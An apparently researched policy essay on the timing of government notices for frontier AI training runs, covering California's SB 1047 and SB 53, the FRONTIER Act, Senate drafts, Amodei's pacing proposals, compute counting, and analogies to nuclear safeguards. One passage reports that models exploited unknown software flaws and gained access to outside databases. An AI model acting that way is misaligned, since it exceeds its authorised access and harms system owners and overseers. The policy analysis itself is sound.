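The bill would also have required operators of large computing clusters to record the identity of any customer using enough computation to train a covered model, assess whether the customer intended to train one, and be able to shut down their machines promptly. Unlike the federal cloud proposal, these duties would have applied to American customers as well as foreign ones. Operators would have kept the records and given them to the Attorney General on request, so the state would not have received a routine report of each run.

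The April version of the California Legislature's *SB1047* (2024) would have created a Frontier Model Division to review developers' yearly certifications and publish summaries of its findings. The legislature dropped the division before passing the bill.

Supporters of early duties could point out that some safeguards are useless if they come late. A developer can test a finished model at any time before release, but it can't protect weights already stolen. Planning a secure facility or a shutdown procedure is also cheaper before thousands of chips are running. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee rejected the complaint that the duties were onerous, partly because they applied only to models with computing costs over $100 million. Heim and Koessler's estimate of $70 million for 10^26 FLOP suggests that the cost condition would have exempted even some models above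 the compute threshold.

In his veto message, Newsom objected that the bill focused on the largest and most expensive models and ignored whether developers used them in risky settings. He wrote that smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous and that the bill could give the public a false sense of security. He objected more to the threshold than to the timing, yet a year later he signed SB 53, which used the same 10^26 threshold. According to Americans for Responsible Innovation, he said the newer law "does a little, not enough".

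Opponents' better argument against the timing was that developers who write a protocol before training have to guess which dangers to test for. Developers who publish their weights also worried about being held responsible for other people's modifications. The need to guess is a good reason to postpone the risk assessment but not the security measures, because a developer can secure its data centre without knowing how well the model will write code or design molecules. A narrower version of SB 1047 could have required security measures, a shutdown procedure and a short notice before training, and a risk assessment once the model existed.

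### Waiting for the finished model

A report at release can contain test results, and the developer doesn't have to reveal its plans in advance. The public can also read it, whereas a notice of what a company is about to build would be difficult to publish.

The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), by John Bailey, calls mandated transparency "the right starting point" because the technology changes faster than prescriptive rules can follow. Singer and colleagues write that governments may entrench ineffective policies if they act too soon, but may leave society exposed if they wait. They see SB 53 as a way to gather evidence for later laws. The law follows the approach *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) called "trust but verify," in which companies choose and disclose their own safety practices and public bodies check those disclosures.

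A legislature gathering evidence can learn as much from a risk assessment in October as in June, but the date matters a great deal if the aim is to prevent a particular model from causing harm. SB 53 allows the developer to publish its report at the moment of release, without giving the state time to read it first. The state also has no power to delay the release if the results are alarming. The strongest constraint is the developer's own framework. If the company has promised not to release a model with certain test results and does so anyway, the Attorney General can seek a penalty of up to $1 million, but by then the model is on the market, and nobody can recall the weights if the developer has published them.

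California could give officials more time without asking developers for forecasts by requiring the report, say, 30 days before release. Officials would then have the test results while release could still be delayed, though they would need the legal power to order a delay. This deadline would not help with theft or accidents during internal use, because both can happen well before the developer chooses a release date. A short notice at the end of training would cover more of this period. At that point the finished weights are most valuable to a thief, and the developer can begin using the model extensively.

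There is little evidence yet of how the state laws work in practice, because only California's was in force in 2026 and most of the reports developers send the state under it are confidential. Singer and colleagues write that risks that were hypothetical when SB 53 passed have become "serious, documented concerns", including models that exploited unknown software flaws and gained access to outside databases. They want California to ensure it receives enough information about serious incidents and to strengthen its capacity to evaluate models. There is no public count of the incident reports or internal-use summaries that developers have filed. The first official overview of incidents, which will be anonymized, is due from 1 January 2027.

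The state's Department of Technology must also recommend by 1 January 2027 whether to change the law's definitions. According to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, this yearly review replaced the Attorney General's power to adjust by regulation which developers the law covers, so any change will need a new vote. The department must consider how well a company can tell before training whether the law will apply to it, with the aim of allowing earlier answers, and whether outsiders can verify the result. Earlier answers and outside verification would both be useful foundations for a planning notice, unless Congress first overrides the state laws, as some federal bills would.

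## Federal proposals of 2026: notice joined to a power to stop training or release

The federal bills and drafts of 2026 would let the government stop a developer from training or releasing a model, a power missing from both BIS's proposed rule of 2024 and California's law. The usefulness of that power depends on when the government learns about the model.

For an order to stop training to be useful, officials have to know about the run before it starts or while it is under way. To block a release, they could first learn of the model when training ends and still have time to test it, as long as the developer may not release it immediately. Internal use is harder to catch because a company can start using a model the day training ends, or use an unfinished version before then.

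Before training, officials would have no test results for the new model to support an order. During training, they could test intermediate copies.

### The FRONTIER Act: power over training without notice of a run

The most detailed proposal is the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a US House bill by Republican Jay Obernolte with sponsors from both parties. It would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict the development, deployment or internal use of a frontier model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". The bill covers harms similar to those in California's law.

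The Secretary could start with a provisional order, based on a preliminary determination. The developer would normally get a warning and a chance to fix the problem first, but the Secretary could skip both if the danger was too imminent to wait. The order would take effect on delivery and expire within 45 days. The developer would have ten days to request a hearing, and the Secretary would have 30 days to decide.

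A final order could then last 90 days and could be renewed if the Secretary made a new finding each time. Even without a renewal, the two orders could stop a run for up to 135 days, which is longer than some large runs take. They would also cover modified versions of the model, so a developer could not get around them by resuming training from a saved copy. Violations would cost up to $10 million a day.

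This is a strong power, but Commerce would have no regular way to learn that a run had begun. The bill would give the department the following information.

| Information | Who provides it | When |
|---|---|---|
| Registration statement | Large developers | Before developing, deploying or operating a frontier model, after an initial grace period; renewed at least yearly |
| Summary of risks from internal use | Large developers | Every three months, or on a schedule agreed with Commerce |
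| Independent assessment | Licensed assessors of very large developers | At least every six months; within seven days if an earlier favourable finding no longer holds |
| Incident report | All frontier developers | 72 hours after the developer has reason to believe that an incident has occurred |
| Release report | All frontier developers | Before or at release |

A large developer has more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years. For a very large developer, the figures are $5 billion and $10 billion. The registration statement resembles New York's and contains nothing about individual runs. A four-month run could therefore start just after one assessment and finish before the next is due.

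The assessors are the best substitute for a notice. They could demand records and access to staff and systems, so they might learn of a run while the company was still planning it. If an assessor found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to refer the matter to the Secretary. Commerce could also order an extra assessment at any time.

This depends on assessors asking about future runs. The bill already lets Commerce set minimum requirements for assessments and add items to the report that very large developers must file after each assessment. Commerce could use either power to ask for the expected compute and start date of every run planned for the next six months.

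Oversight of smaller developers would still have a gap. The emergency power covers every frontier developer, but a company that had spent $3 billion on AI over three years would have no licensed assessor, only a yearly audit of whether it followed its own safety framework. Commerce might first learn of the company's new model from an incident report or the release report. Incident reports would be more useful than California's, because theft of a model's weights or loss of control over a model would count as an incident even if nobody was hurt.

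The bill's definition of a frontier model may also delay the use of this power. Like California's, it covers a model that "was trained" with more than 10^26 operations. On a strict reading, the Secretary could not act on a run planned at 2 × 10^26 FLOP until it was half finished. That reading is more plausible here than in California, because the bill's definition of a developer omits California's wording about the compute a company intends to use. Extending the definition to models that a developer intends to train above the threshold would remove the ambiguity. It would still exclude the models near the frontier that stay below 10^26 FLOP, and the bill lets Commerce raise the threshold but not lower it.

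Late information would also matter more under this bill than it does today, because emergency orders would become the federal government's only way to restrict a model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk. Officials now improvise, as when the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Anthropic's Fable model, which in practice forced the company to withdraw it from the public. LawAI, a legal research group, describes this episode and concludes that Congress urgently needs to create a proper framework. The bill would give developers a predictable procedure, but officials who learned of a dangerous run too late would have no other power to use.

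States could do little to fill the gap, because the bill would bar them from imposing new obligations on developers to disclose information about a model's training where the disclosure relates to catastrophic risk. New York, for example, probably could not expand its registration statement into a planning notice.

### The Senate draft and Anthropic's framework: power over release

In September, Republican senators John Thune and Ted Cruz and Democratic senator Amy Klobuchar were negotiating a different bill. It would make companies responsible for designing safe products and give the federal courts a role, according to *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks* (Rozen, 2026). Stan (2026) adds in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that the government could block the release of certain models it judged unsafe, and that a company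 could challenge the decision in court. The negotiators had not published a text, and the reported terms do not specify when a company would have to tell the government about a model.

To use a power to stop a release, officials need some notice before the release, though not necessarily notice of training. Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) describes the closest power in the reported terms, which would let the Commerce Secretary request proof that developers are taking reasonable steps to prevent harm. An official can only ask about a model they know exists, and if the law set no waiting period, a company could release its model before anyone asked.

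Compulsory testing would solve much of this problem. If a model had to be tested before release, the developer would have to tell the testers about it, so a separate notice requirement would be unnecessary. Klobuchar wants developers to work with government experts to test their models, and the main dispute was over who runs the tests.

Anthropic had published a framework with a similar aim in June. Quartz (2026) reported that it called for mandatory independent testing and for legal authority to block or delay the deployment of models that pose catastrophic risks. It would cover models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP if the company earned over $500 million from AI or spent over $1 billion on AI research and development. The EU uses the same compute threshold, so a developer that sells in Europe could send American officials the estimate it already has to prepare for the European Commission.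 If testing had to come before deployment, officials would know about a model in time to block or delay its deployment. But this authority would not apply to a model that a company used only internally, unless "deployment" included internal use.

Anthropic followed the framework with a draft bill in October. A month later its chief executive asked for power over training too.

### Amodei's proposal: an assessment at the start and a wait at the end

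In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues that stopping or pausing AI development is infeasible and undesirable, but that developers must slow down enough to manage the risks. His early outline for legislation has five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators embedded in companies, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and a way of pacing progress at the frontier.

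Two of these elements concern the start of training. According to Parekh's *AI: Pacing 2.0, and Who Writes the AI Rules in 2027* (2026), developers would have to assess every frontier model when training or internal use begins, and the government could block a training run as well as a release. Parekh, a former Goldman Sachs analyst, calls the result "something close to a license to train" because an agency could stop a run without showing that the danger was imminent. Under the FRONTIER Act, an agency would have to show this.

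Of the proposals with a power over training, Amodei's comes closest to providing the information in time. The embedded evaluators would have the same kind of access as employees and would almost certainly notice preparations for a very large run. The risk assessment is less reliable as a notice, because a developer can complete it without sending it to anyone, and an assessment due when training starts arrives after the company has committed its chips. An agency deciding whether a run may begin would need the assessment several weeks earlier.

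The agency would also need evidence on which to base its decision. In September, Amodei had considered limiting the compute that companies use for capabilities research. He now prefers to block models that reach a certain level of ability without matching safety and security measures. Before a run, the agency could judge that ability only from forecasts and the developer's previous model. It would need early notice to prepare, and repeated tests during the run to know when to intervene. A compute cap would have been easier to apply in advance, but it would not reward a developer for making its models safer.

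The speed limit depends on a different date, the end of training. A company would wait 60 to 90 days after training a new frontier model before using it for AI research, so the agency would need a notice within days of completion. Sixty days would cover the four weeks of preparation that Erben and colleagues use as an illustration and leave a month for tests.

The rule would need to define precisely when training ends. Otherwise a company could keep a run formally open while its researchers worked with intermediate copies, or describe a new model as an update of an old one.

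Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version for itself as an experiment, and The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that the period could grow. Two weeks is too short for an agency that first learns of the model when training ends. The commitment covers only models that advance the frontier of capabilities, which leaves Anthropic to judge whether a new model does.

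OpenAI published its own essay on the same day, which Parekh points out mentions neither a government role nor a waiting period. The essay disclosed that in September the company had paused training its most capable models. Outsiders learned of this major change in training plans about two months later, and only because the company chose to announce it.

### Reporting the use of AI to build AI

Americans for Responsible Innovation, the advocacy group that criticised SB 53 for its lack of verification, has proposed that companies disclose how they use AI to build new models. The reportable event would be that use of AI, however much compute any one training run took.

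The idea addresses a weakness of all three triggers based on compute, which is that a compute threshold does not measure the improvement when a model designs better training methods for its successor. The disclosure could also come early, since the older model may be doing this work months before anyone decides the size of the next run.

It would also make Amodei's speed limit easier to enforce. An agency that knows only when training ended can't tell whether the company is respecting the wait. The agency also needs to know which models are doing research, on what tasks and with how much human review. The FRONTIER Act's quarterly summaries would cover some of this, but they concern catastrophic risks from internal use, and a company could describe those without saying how much of its research it has automated.

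It is hard to decide when companies should report their use of AI in research, because that use grows gradually and, unlike a training run, has no clear start or end. A quarterly report would avoid the need to define a reporting event but could delay the information by up to three months. The law could instead require a notice at specified steps, such as when a company first lets a model launch training experiments without human approval. Officials could check from access logs whether that step had occurred more easily than they could check a claim about what share of the research AI performs.

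Disclosure of this kind can't show how large the next run will be or when it will finish, so it would complement a compute notice. The reports would have to be confidential because they would reveal research methods that competitors would like to copy.

### Delay, unclear standards and regulatory capture

Some critics think these proposals would intervene too late. In *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, Westover (2026) compares plans that require a company to convince auditors a model is safe before deploying it to driving towards a cliff and braking only near the edge. He adds that thieves could steal a company's research discoveries even if it never built a dangerous model. This is a strong objection to the Senate draft and Anthropic's June framework, both of which focus on release. Amodei's newer proposal partly addresses it by also covering training and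 internal use.

Others doubt that the speed limit would slow progress much. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used a model of AI progress from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. A 60-day wait delayed superintelligence by only about four months, and a 14-day wait by 37 days, because researchers kept working with the previous AI model, which was only slightly weaker. Both delays are shorter than the extra year or two that Amodei had argued in September could greatly reduce the risk. The figures depend on the forecasting model, but the mechanism is plausible, and it suggests that the wait is more useful for testing than for slowing progress. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds the 14-day promise so inadequate that it nearly leaves him speechless.

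Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, calls Amodei's essay a step in the right direction but would pause AI research as soon as possible and seek an agreement with China. He thinks making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than the American lead. Amodei had already argued that a pause would risk letting authoritarian states build the technology first. If Lifland is right, notifying one government is not enough, and an international agreement would need its own reporting rules.

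Westover's other main objection is that nobody yet knows how to make a compelling case that a model capable enough to be dangerous is safe, so decisions about stopping will rest on unprincipled judgements under heavy pressure to continue. This is even more true of an unfinished model. The FRONTIER Act would require written reasons, a hearing and stated conditions for lifting an order, and Amodei also asks for a defined administrative process to prevent arbitrary decisions. These procedures protect developers but don't define when a run is too dangerous to continue. Narrower grounds, such as stolen weights, missing security measures or a shutdown procedure that failed a test, would be easier to apply. Officials could check security measures and shutdown procedures before training, so an early notice would have a practical use.

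Westover also fears a kind of regulatory capture in which companies keep operating dangerously with official approval. The more common charge is that large developers want rules that burden their smaller rivals. Amodei acknowledged in his September 2026 essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, that Anthropic's support for regulation had drawn such accusations.

The FRONTIER Act's sponsors have a good answer to the second charge. In a statement published by Rep. Obernolte's office, the Republican Scott Franklin says the bill covers only the handful of companies building the most powerful models and leaves start-ups alone. The bill addresses Westover's objection less well. It would require assessors to be independent of the industry and let Commerce revoke their licences, but each developer would still choose its own assessor. This problem affects a notice of compute and dates less than a verdict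 on safety, because the notice leaves little to negotiate and officials can compare it with billing records.

### Where the proposals stand in December 2026

None of these proposals is law. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) records that the FRONTIER Act was introduced on 23 July and referred to two House committees the same day. No vote on it is known. It will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027 unless both chambers pass it first.

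The Senate talks had stalled by late September, according to *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026). Cruz said any committee work on a bill would have to wait for the session between the November election and the new Congress. Newsquawk (2026), a financial news service, relayed a report that the three senators had been close to proposing a bill when disagreements with Anthropic put the agreement on hold. No official text has appeared.

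Anthropic's draft has no formal status unless a member of Congress introduces it, and Amodei's principles are not yet a bill. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) describes their reception outside Anthropic as chilly. The federal government also does not require the disclosure that Americans for Responsible Innovation wants.

Democrats will control both chambers from January, and Parekh reports that Senate Democrats are preparing comprehensive AI legislation. Londono (2026), writing for the libertarian Cato Institute in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, points out that the administration prefers light regulation and could veto any bill. A bill requiring a short, confidential notice of large runs might avoid a veto more easily than one creating a power to stop them.

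## Models that pass the threshold through later training or on several clouds

Planning, crossing and completion triggers depend on a training run having a beginning, a running total and an end. But developers often keep training a model after releasing it, and some companies train another company's model further. The combined total can then pass a threshold even though no single run does.

Suppose a developer uses 0.7 × 10^26 FLOP for pre-training between 1 January and 31 March. From 1 April, post-training adds 0.1 × 10^26 FLOP a month. The developer releases the model on 1 May, when the total is 0.8 × 10^26, and continues training it at the same rate. The total reaches 10^26 at the end of June and exceeds that figure on 1 July.

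### How much compute goes to post-training

In this example, post-training makes up 30% of the total when the model reaches the threshold. Published shares are mostly lower. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning took about 1.4 million chip-hours for the language models it examines, or 17% of the total excluding the data generated in advance. The paper predicts that this share will grow, because models that reason at length or use tools produce much more text during training.

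*Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) studies how best to divide a fixed amount of compute between pre-training and reinforcement learning. The best share for reinforcement learning rose from about 20% for models with 50 million parameters to about 28% for models with 680 million. The largest models are hundreds of times bigger, so this trend does not support a precise estimate for them.

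Some developers still do very little post-training. *EngGPT2* (2026), a technical report that adds up a language model's compute to classify it under EU law, gives about 235,000 chip-hours for pre-training and 4,000 for post-training. Post-training used 1.7% as many chip-hours as pre-training but only about 0.65% as many operations, because the chips ran at a much lower utilisation. Legal thresholds count operations, so the 17% share of chip-hours may also overstate how much reinforcement learning adds to the total counted towards a threshold.

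A model whose pre-training ends just below the threshold can pass it with a modest amount of post-training. If pre-training uses 0.9 × 10^26 FLOP, post-training that adds 12% of that amount takes the total past 10^26.

### Three ways of counting the same model

BIS's 2024 proposal applied its threshold to "any AI model training run", as quoted in Steptoe's *BIS Proposes New Reporting Requirements for Advanced AI Models and Computing Clusters*. If pre-training and each month of post-training count as separate runs, none comes close to the threshold. If all the post-training counts as one run, it passes 10^26 by itself the following February. The developer crosses in July only if pre-training and post-training together count as one run.

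Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), the EU counts compute over the model's whole life, which includes everything the developer does to it once pre-training has begun, even after release. The EU's actual threshold is 10^25 FLOP, which this model would pass in mid-January. The table below applies the EU's method to a threshold of 10^26 FLOP to compare it with the other methods of counting. The same problem arises at the EU's threshold for a model trained with a tenth of the compute.

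California also counts later fine-tuning and modifications, along with the initial training, toward its threshold, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. But passing the threshold doesn't by itself trigger a report, because the main report is due when a developer releases a model.

The dates depend on how the developer plans. In the middle column, it decides by early October to do six months of post-training, for a total of 1.3 × 10^26 FLOP. In the last column, it approves each month's training on the 15th of the month before, so it commits on 15 June to passing the threshold. The table assumes that the developer has no other large models.

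| Way of counting | Six months of post-training planned from the outset | Each month approved separately |
|---|---|---|
| BIS proposal, each stage a separate run | No report | No report |
| BIS proposal, all training one run | 15 October, before pre-training | 15 July |
| EU method, with a threshold of 10^26 | Within two weeks of the estimate made before pre-training | 29 June |
| California | Release report by 1 May | Release report with the first substantially modified version after 15 June, if there is one |

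Counting each run separately is the weakest method because a developer can avoid reporting by dividing its training into stages. Cumulative counting prevents this but still lets a developer delay its notice by planning one month at a time. The Commission could object that a developer that trains the same model every month can foresee later runs long before approving them. The guidelines' standard of reasonable foreseeability supports this view, but no court has ruled on it.

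Cumulative counting also needs rules for combined models. Suppose a developer combines ten models, each trained with 10^25 FLOP, into one that uses only some of its parts for each token. The Commission counts the compute used to train all the weights, which is 10^26 FLOP. Erben and colleagues would by default count only the largest amount used for any one of the ten, which is 10^25 FLOP, because combining existing models doesn't necessarily create new abilities. They concede that a developer could use this rule to hide compute.

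### Setting a reporting date when training continues

A planning trigger has to be tied to a decision, but a developer that trains a model continuously may make only a series of small ones. Erben and colleagues suggest that developers should give notice when they commit to a training regime projected to pass the threshold within a set period. They do not specify how long that period should be.

If the period were six months, a developer that committed on 1 April to continuous post-training would have to notify the authority then, because it would project a total of 1.3 × 10^26 FLOP by the end of September. The authority would learn of the model a month before its release and three months before it crossed the threshold. If the period were two months, the developer would not have to notify the authority until about the release date.

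A longer period gives more warning but produces more false alarms. With a one-year period, a developer that had used 0.1 × 10^26 FLOP and was adding 0.08 × 10^26 a month would have to notify, although it would be eleven months from the threshold and might well change its plans.

The proposal still depends on a commitment, so a developer that approves its training one month at a time could argue that it never made one. To prevent this, an authority could require developers to project their recent monthly rate forward unless they have decided to stop. In this case, the developer would have to notify by 1 May, after the first month of post-training.

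Erben and colleagues also point out that large-scale post-training requires less preparation. The developer already has an architecture and may need fewer scaling experiments, so it can begin soon after deciding to train. A two-week filing deadline therefore takes up a larger share of the advance notice than it would for a new model.

Requiring a report when training crosses the threshold avoids the question of intent, but the crossing may come long after release. In the example, it comes two months after the model's public release. If post-training slowed to 0.02 × 10^26 FLOP a month after release, it would come ten months after. Under the EU's rules, the duties to test the model and reduce its risks would then begin only once the model was already in wide use. The model would also barely change on the day of the crossing, so the date would be a poor guide to when its abilities changed.

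A completion trigger may never take effect if the developer keeps updating the model until the model is withdrawn. The law could instead require a report with each major version, but the developer decides what counts as a major version. It could also require a new report each time total training compute grows by a fixed amount. If that amount were 0.25 × 10^26 FLOP, the developer in the example would report again in mid-September, two and a half months after the crossing. It would not have to file new reports while training was paused.

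### When a second company continues the training

The European Commission treats further training differently when another company carries it out. That company becomes the "provider" of the modified model, and so responsible for it, if the further training uses more than a third of the original training compute. The Commission calls this an indicative criterion and expects few modifications to meet it at present.

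Suppose a second company takes over the example model on 1 April and adds 0.1 × 10^26 FLOP a month. Around 10 June, the added compute passes the limit of a third of the original compute, or about 0.23 × 10^26 FLOP. The original model is already above the EU's real threshold, so the modified model is also presumed to present systemic risk, and the second company must notify the Commission.

The rule leaves a gap for models just below the threshold. If the original developer used 9 × 10^24 FLOP and a second company adds 2 × 10^24, the total is 1.1 × 10^25. The second company doesn't become the provider because it added less than a third of the original compute, and the first company's own total is still below the threshold. Neither company appears to be required to notify the Commission, although the Commission could still designate the model on its own initiative.

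The second company may not know how much compute the first one used. If it can't be expected to know or estimate the figure, the limit is instead a third of a legal threshold. If the original is a systemic-risk model, that is about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. Otherwise it is about 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP, because the Commission generally treats models as general-purpose from 10^23 FLOP.

The difference can be decisive. Thomson Reuters continued the training of Alibaba's open Qwen models, and *Thomson* reports that the final run of its larger model took three weeks on a cluster of at most 368 Nvidia B200 chips. If all 368 had run at only 20% of the peak speed of the older H100, the run would have used about 1.3 × 10^23 FLOP, four times the lower limit.

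The original model uses about 17 billion parameters per token. If Alibaba trained it on 36 trillion tokens, the original compute was about 3.7 × 10^24 FLOP. A third of that is 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP, roughly nine times what the final run would have used. On these assumptions, the company would be the provider only if it could not estimate the original compute.

Erben and colleagues would close the gap by requiring notice once the original and later training combined are reasonably certain to pass the threshold. *Key concerns with the General-Purpose AI Guidelines under the EU AI Act*, an industry submission on the Commission's draft, opposed adding the two together. It warned that a small company could take on the duties of a systemic-risk provider after a minor change, and that developers might avoid small safety improvements to stay under the threshold. It also pointed out that developers would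 disclose their compute only to the authorities.

The last problem is easy to solve, because the second company could report only what it adds and the AI Office could combine the figures. The worry about minor changes is more serious and calls for a minimum size. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) offers a possible figure. The paper addresses the concern that developers might keep a model below the threshold and then extend it by fine-tuning. It found that fine-tuning improved a language model's performance by a statistically significant amount, about 2%, once fine-tuning reached 14.4% of the initial training compute. It therefore recommended that the United States count fine-tuning towards its threshold when fine-tuning exceeds 15% of the original compute.

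Pistillo and Villalobos proposed the 15% figure for the executive order that President Trump has since revoked, but the EU could use it as a minimum for companies that further train another company's model. Adding 2 × 10^24 FLOP to a model trained with 9 × 10^24 would then count, since it is 22% of the original compute, while a small safety fix would not. The evidence for exactly 15% is thin. They acknowledge that their estimates come from experiments not designed to measure such effects, and fine-tuning can improve narrow abilities far more than average performance.

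The 15% limit would be a less attractive rule for a developer's own fine-tuning than the EU's practice of counting everything. A developer that used 0.9 × 10^26 FLOP on pre-training and 0.13 × 10^26 on fine-tuning would pass 10^26 in total without having to count the fine-tuning.

California's vetoed SB 1047 used a fixed amount. According to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, it would have covered a model made by fine-tuning an already covered model using at least 3 × 10^25 operations. With a fixed amount, the second company doesn't need to find out how much compute the original training used. But this provision would not have applied to the example model, because its pre-training stayed below 10^26 operations.

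SB 53, the California law now in force, is unclear about a second company that trains a model further, because its definition of a frontier developer refers to the company's own compute. If one company uses 0.7 × 10^26 FLOP to train a model and another adds 0.4 × 10^26, it is doubtful whether the law covers either of them.

### The dispute over synthetic data

A model's total also depends on whether the developer counts the compute it used to generate training data. The Commission's rule counts this compute unless the data is publicly accessible. Recital 111 of the AI Act supports the rule by listing synthetic data generation among the activities that belong in the total.

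Erben and colleagues would not count the compute used to generate data that a developer could reuse for other models. They compare generating such data to compiling an ordinary dataset, which nobody counts as training. They add that the amount of compute used per example is partly arbitrary, because a developer may generate ten answers or a hundred to keep one. The *Key concerns with the General-Purpose AI Guidelines under the EU AI Act* submission goes further and calls it technically infeasible to isolate the compute used to generate the synthetic part of a dataset.

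That seems exaggerated for data a developer generates on its own chips, since the developer can record chip-hours for generation as it does for training. Dividing that compute among several models that share the data is harder. The Commission's rule also lets developers reduce their totals by publishing the data, though competitors could then use it too.

Both sides count the compute used to generate data that depend on the current state of the model in training. For AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned the board game Go by playing against itself, searching for each move took about 5.4 × 10^13 FLOP, while training on the result took about 10^11. A count without the search would have missed almost all the compute. Reinforcement learning for language models has a similar pattern, and *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* reports that generating answers accounts for most of the chip-hours. Most reinforcement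 learning therefore counts toward the total whichever side is right.

Under the Commission's method, a model's total can jump when its developer adds reusable data. Suppose the developer in the example adds data on 1 June that took 0.15 × 10^26 FLOP to generate for another project. The total immediately rises from 0.9 × 10^26 to 1.05 × 10^26, a month before the expected crossing. If developers reported the compute used to generate data separately, an authority could see whether it put the model over the threshold, and could still compare models if the rule later changed.

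### Adding up training on several clouds

Now suppose the developer rents chips for pre-training from one cloud provider and for post-training from another. By 1 July, the first has supplied 0.7 × 10^26 FLOP and the second 0.3 × 10^26. Each would correctly conclude that its own machines had not passed the threshold. If the developer did the post-training in its own data centre, no cloud provider would have any record of the post-training.

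A developer may divide a run for reasons other than evasion. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that some developers pre-train on their own machines while others use specialised providers, and a company may switch between them because of price or chip supply. Even adding up all providers' records would not give the model's total training compute, because those records also cover experiments, other models and ordinary use.

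The developer is in the best position to add up a model's training compute. Under the European Commission's hardware method, it can calculate the compute for each period separately and add the results, and it could do the same for each site. *EngGPT2* already adds up the compute from training phases with different utilisation rates in this way. If the developer's report also listed the sites, chips and dates, an authority could check each part of the total against a provider's billing records.

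An authority could instead combine reports from the providers, but they would have to report customers whose compute use was well below the legal threshold. If a run is divided equally among four providers, each supplies only a quarter of the compute. If every provider reported every three months on customers that had used more than 10^25 FLOP, the authority would receive the figures for pre-training in April and for the first three months of post-training in July. It would then know that the customer's total had reached 10^26, and could ask which jobs belonged to one model. It would also receive many reports about customers that were not training a large model, and it would need a way to recognise the same customer under different company names.

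The location of data centres is a further obstacle for the EU. Erben and colleagues estimate that about 75% are outside Europe, so the Commission would need help from other governments or voluntary cooperation. They suggest encouraging developers to request usage records from their cloud providers and submit them as evidence. These records could confirm the parts of a run that a developer declares, but would not reveal a provider that it leaves out.

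## What nuclear safeguards and bank cash reports show about timing

AI reporting rules are too new to show how early or late notices work in practice, but nuclear inspectors and American banks have about fifty years of experience with the timing of reports. Governments originally had to report a new nuclear plant shortly before it received nuclear material, and later had to report it when they decided to build it. American banks must report at threshold crossing, when a customer's cash transactions pass a fixed amount.

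Compute governance researchers have already drawn on both fields. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* compares compute with uranium, and Egan and Heim took from banking the idea that cloud providers should check their customers.

### Why nuclear inspectors asked for earlier notice

Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1970, countries without nuclear weapons accept inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that they do not divert nuclear material to weapons. Each country's safeguards agreement requires the country to send the IAEA the design of a new plant "as early as possible" before nuclear material arrives. Code 3.1 of a more detailed document, the Subsidiary Arrangements, sets the deadline.

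The 1976 version of Code 3.1 normally required countries to submit a plant's design 180 days before the plant was due to receive nuclear material. In practice, the information arrived between 30 and 180 days ahead, according to a 1992 IAEA paper reproduced in *Review of the Negotiation of the Model Protocol Additional to the Agreement(s)* (Rosenthal, Saum-Manning and colleagues, 2010). Since the country decided when to bring in the material, it also controlled the date of its own notice.

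After the Gulf War of 1991, inspectors discovered a secret nuclear weapons programme in Iraq. Three large plants were at an advanced stage of construction but had not yet received nuclear material, so Iraq had no firm obligation to declare them. An earlier reporting deadline would have made it a violation to build them without declaring them. It might not have exposed them, though, because Iraq was already breaking the existing rules by running other undeclared plants that did contain nuclear material.

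The Carnegie Endowment (2009) explains that the old deadline also left the IAEA too little time to prepare. According to the 1992 paper, earlier notice would let the agency ask for a plant to be made easier to inspect while its design could still change, develop new inspection methods, budget for the work, and install its equipment during construction.

Governments raised objections similar to those that American companies later made to BIS's proposed rule. Germany, Canada, Cuba and Egypt thought it would be hard to tell which information mattered at the earliest stage. India and Zaire considered such information too trivial and too expensive to collect. Brazil, also speaking for Argentina, suggested a series of reports, and in February 1992 the IAEA's Board of Governors adopted a version with several stages.

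| Stage | What the country reports | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Decision to build | Purpose, general character, planned capacity and location | As soon as the government decides to build the plant or authorises construction |
| Design and construction | Further details as the design develops | Early in each phase |
| Before construction | Full questionnaire based on the construction plan | 180 days before construction starts |
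| Before operation | Full questionnaire based on the finished plant | 180 days before nuclear material first arrives |

Reporting in stages largely resolves the objection that early information is vague, since a country only has to report what it knows at the time. The old deadline also remains as a final check. The three notices that Erben and colleagues propose for AI follow a similar pattern.

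The Board's decision didn't bind every country immediately, because each had to amend its own Subsidiary Arrangements, according to the IAEA's *Strengthening of the Safeguards System* (1992). In 2009, more than 60 countries with little or no nuclear material still had no comparable obligation.

### Iran's return to the older deadline

Iran accepted the new version in February 2003, shortly after its secret uranium-enrichment plant at Natanz was discovered. Enrichment makes uranium usable as reactor fuel or, at much higher levels, in weapons. On 29 March 2007, Iran told the IAEA that it had suspended the new version, which its parliament had not ratified, and would return to the 1976 deadline. In the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2007), the Director General replied that a country could not change the arrangements on its own and that the agreement had no procedure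 for suspending them.

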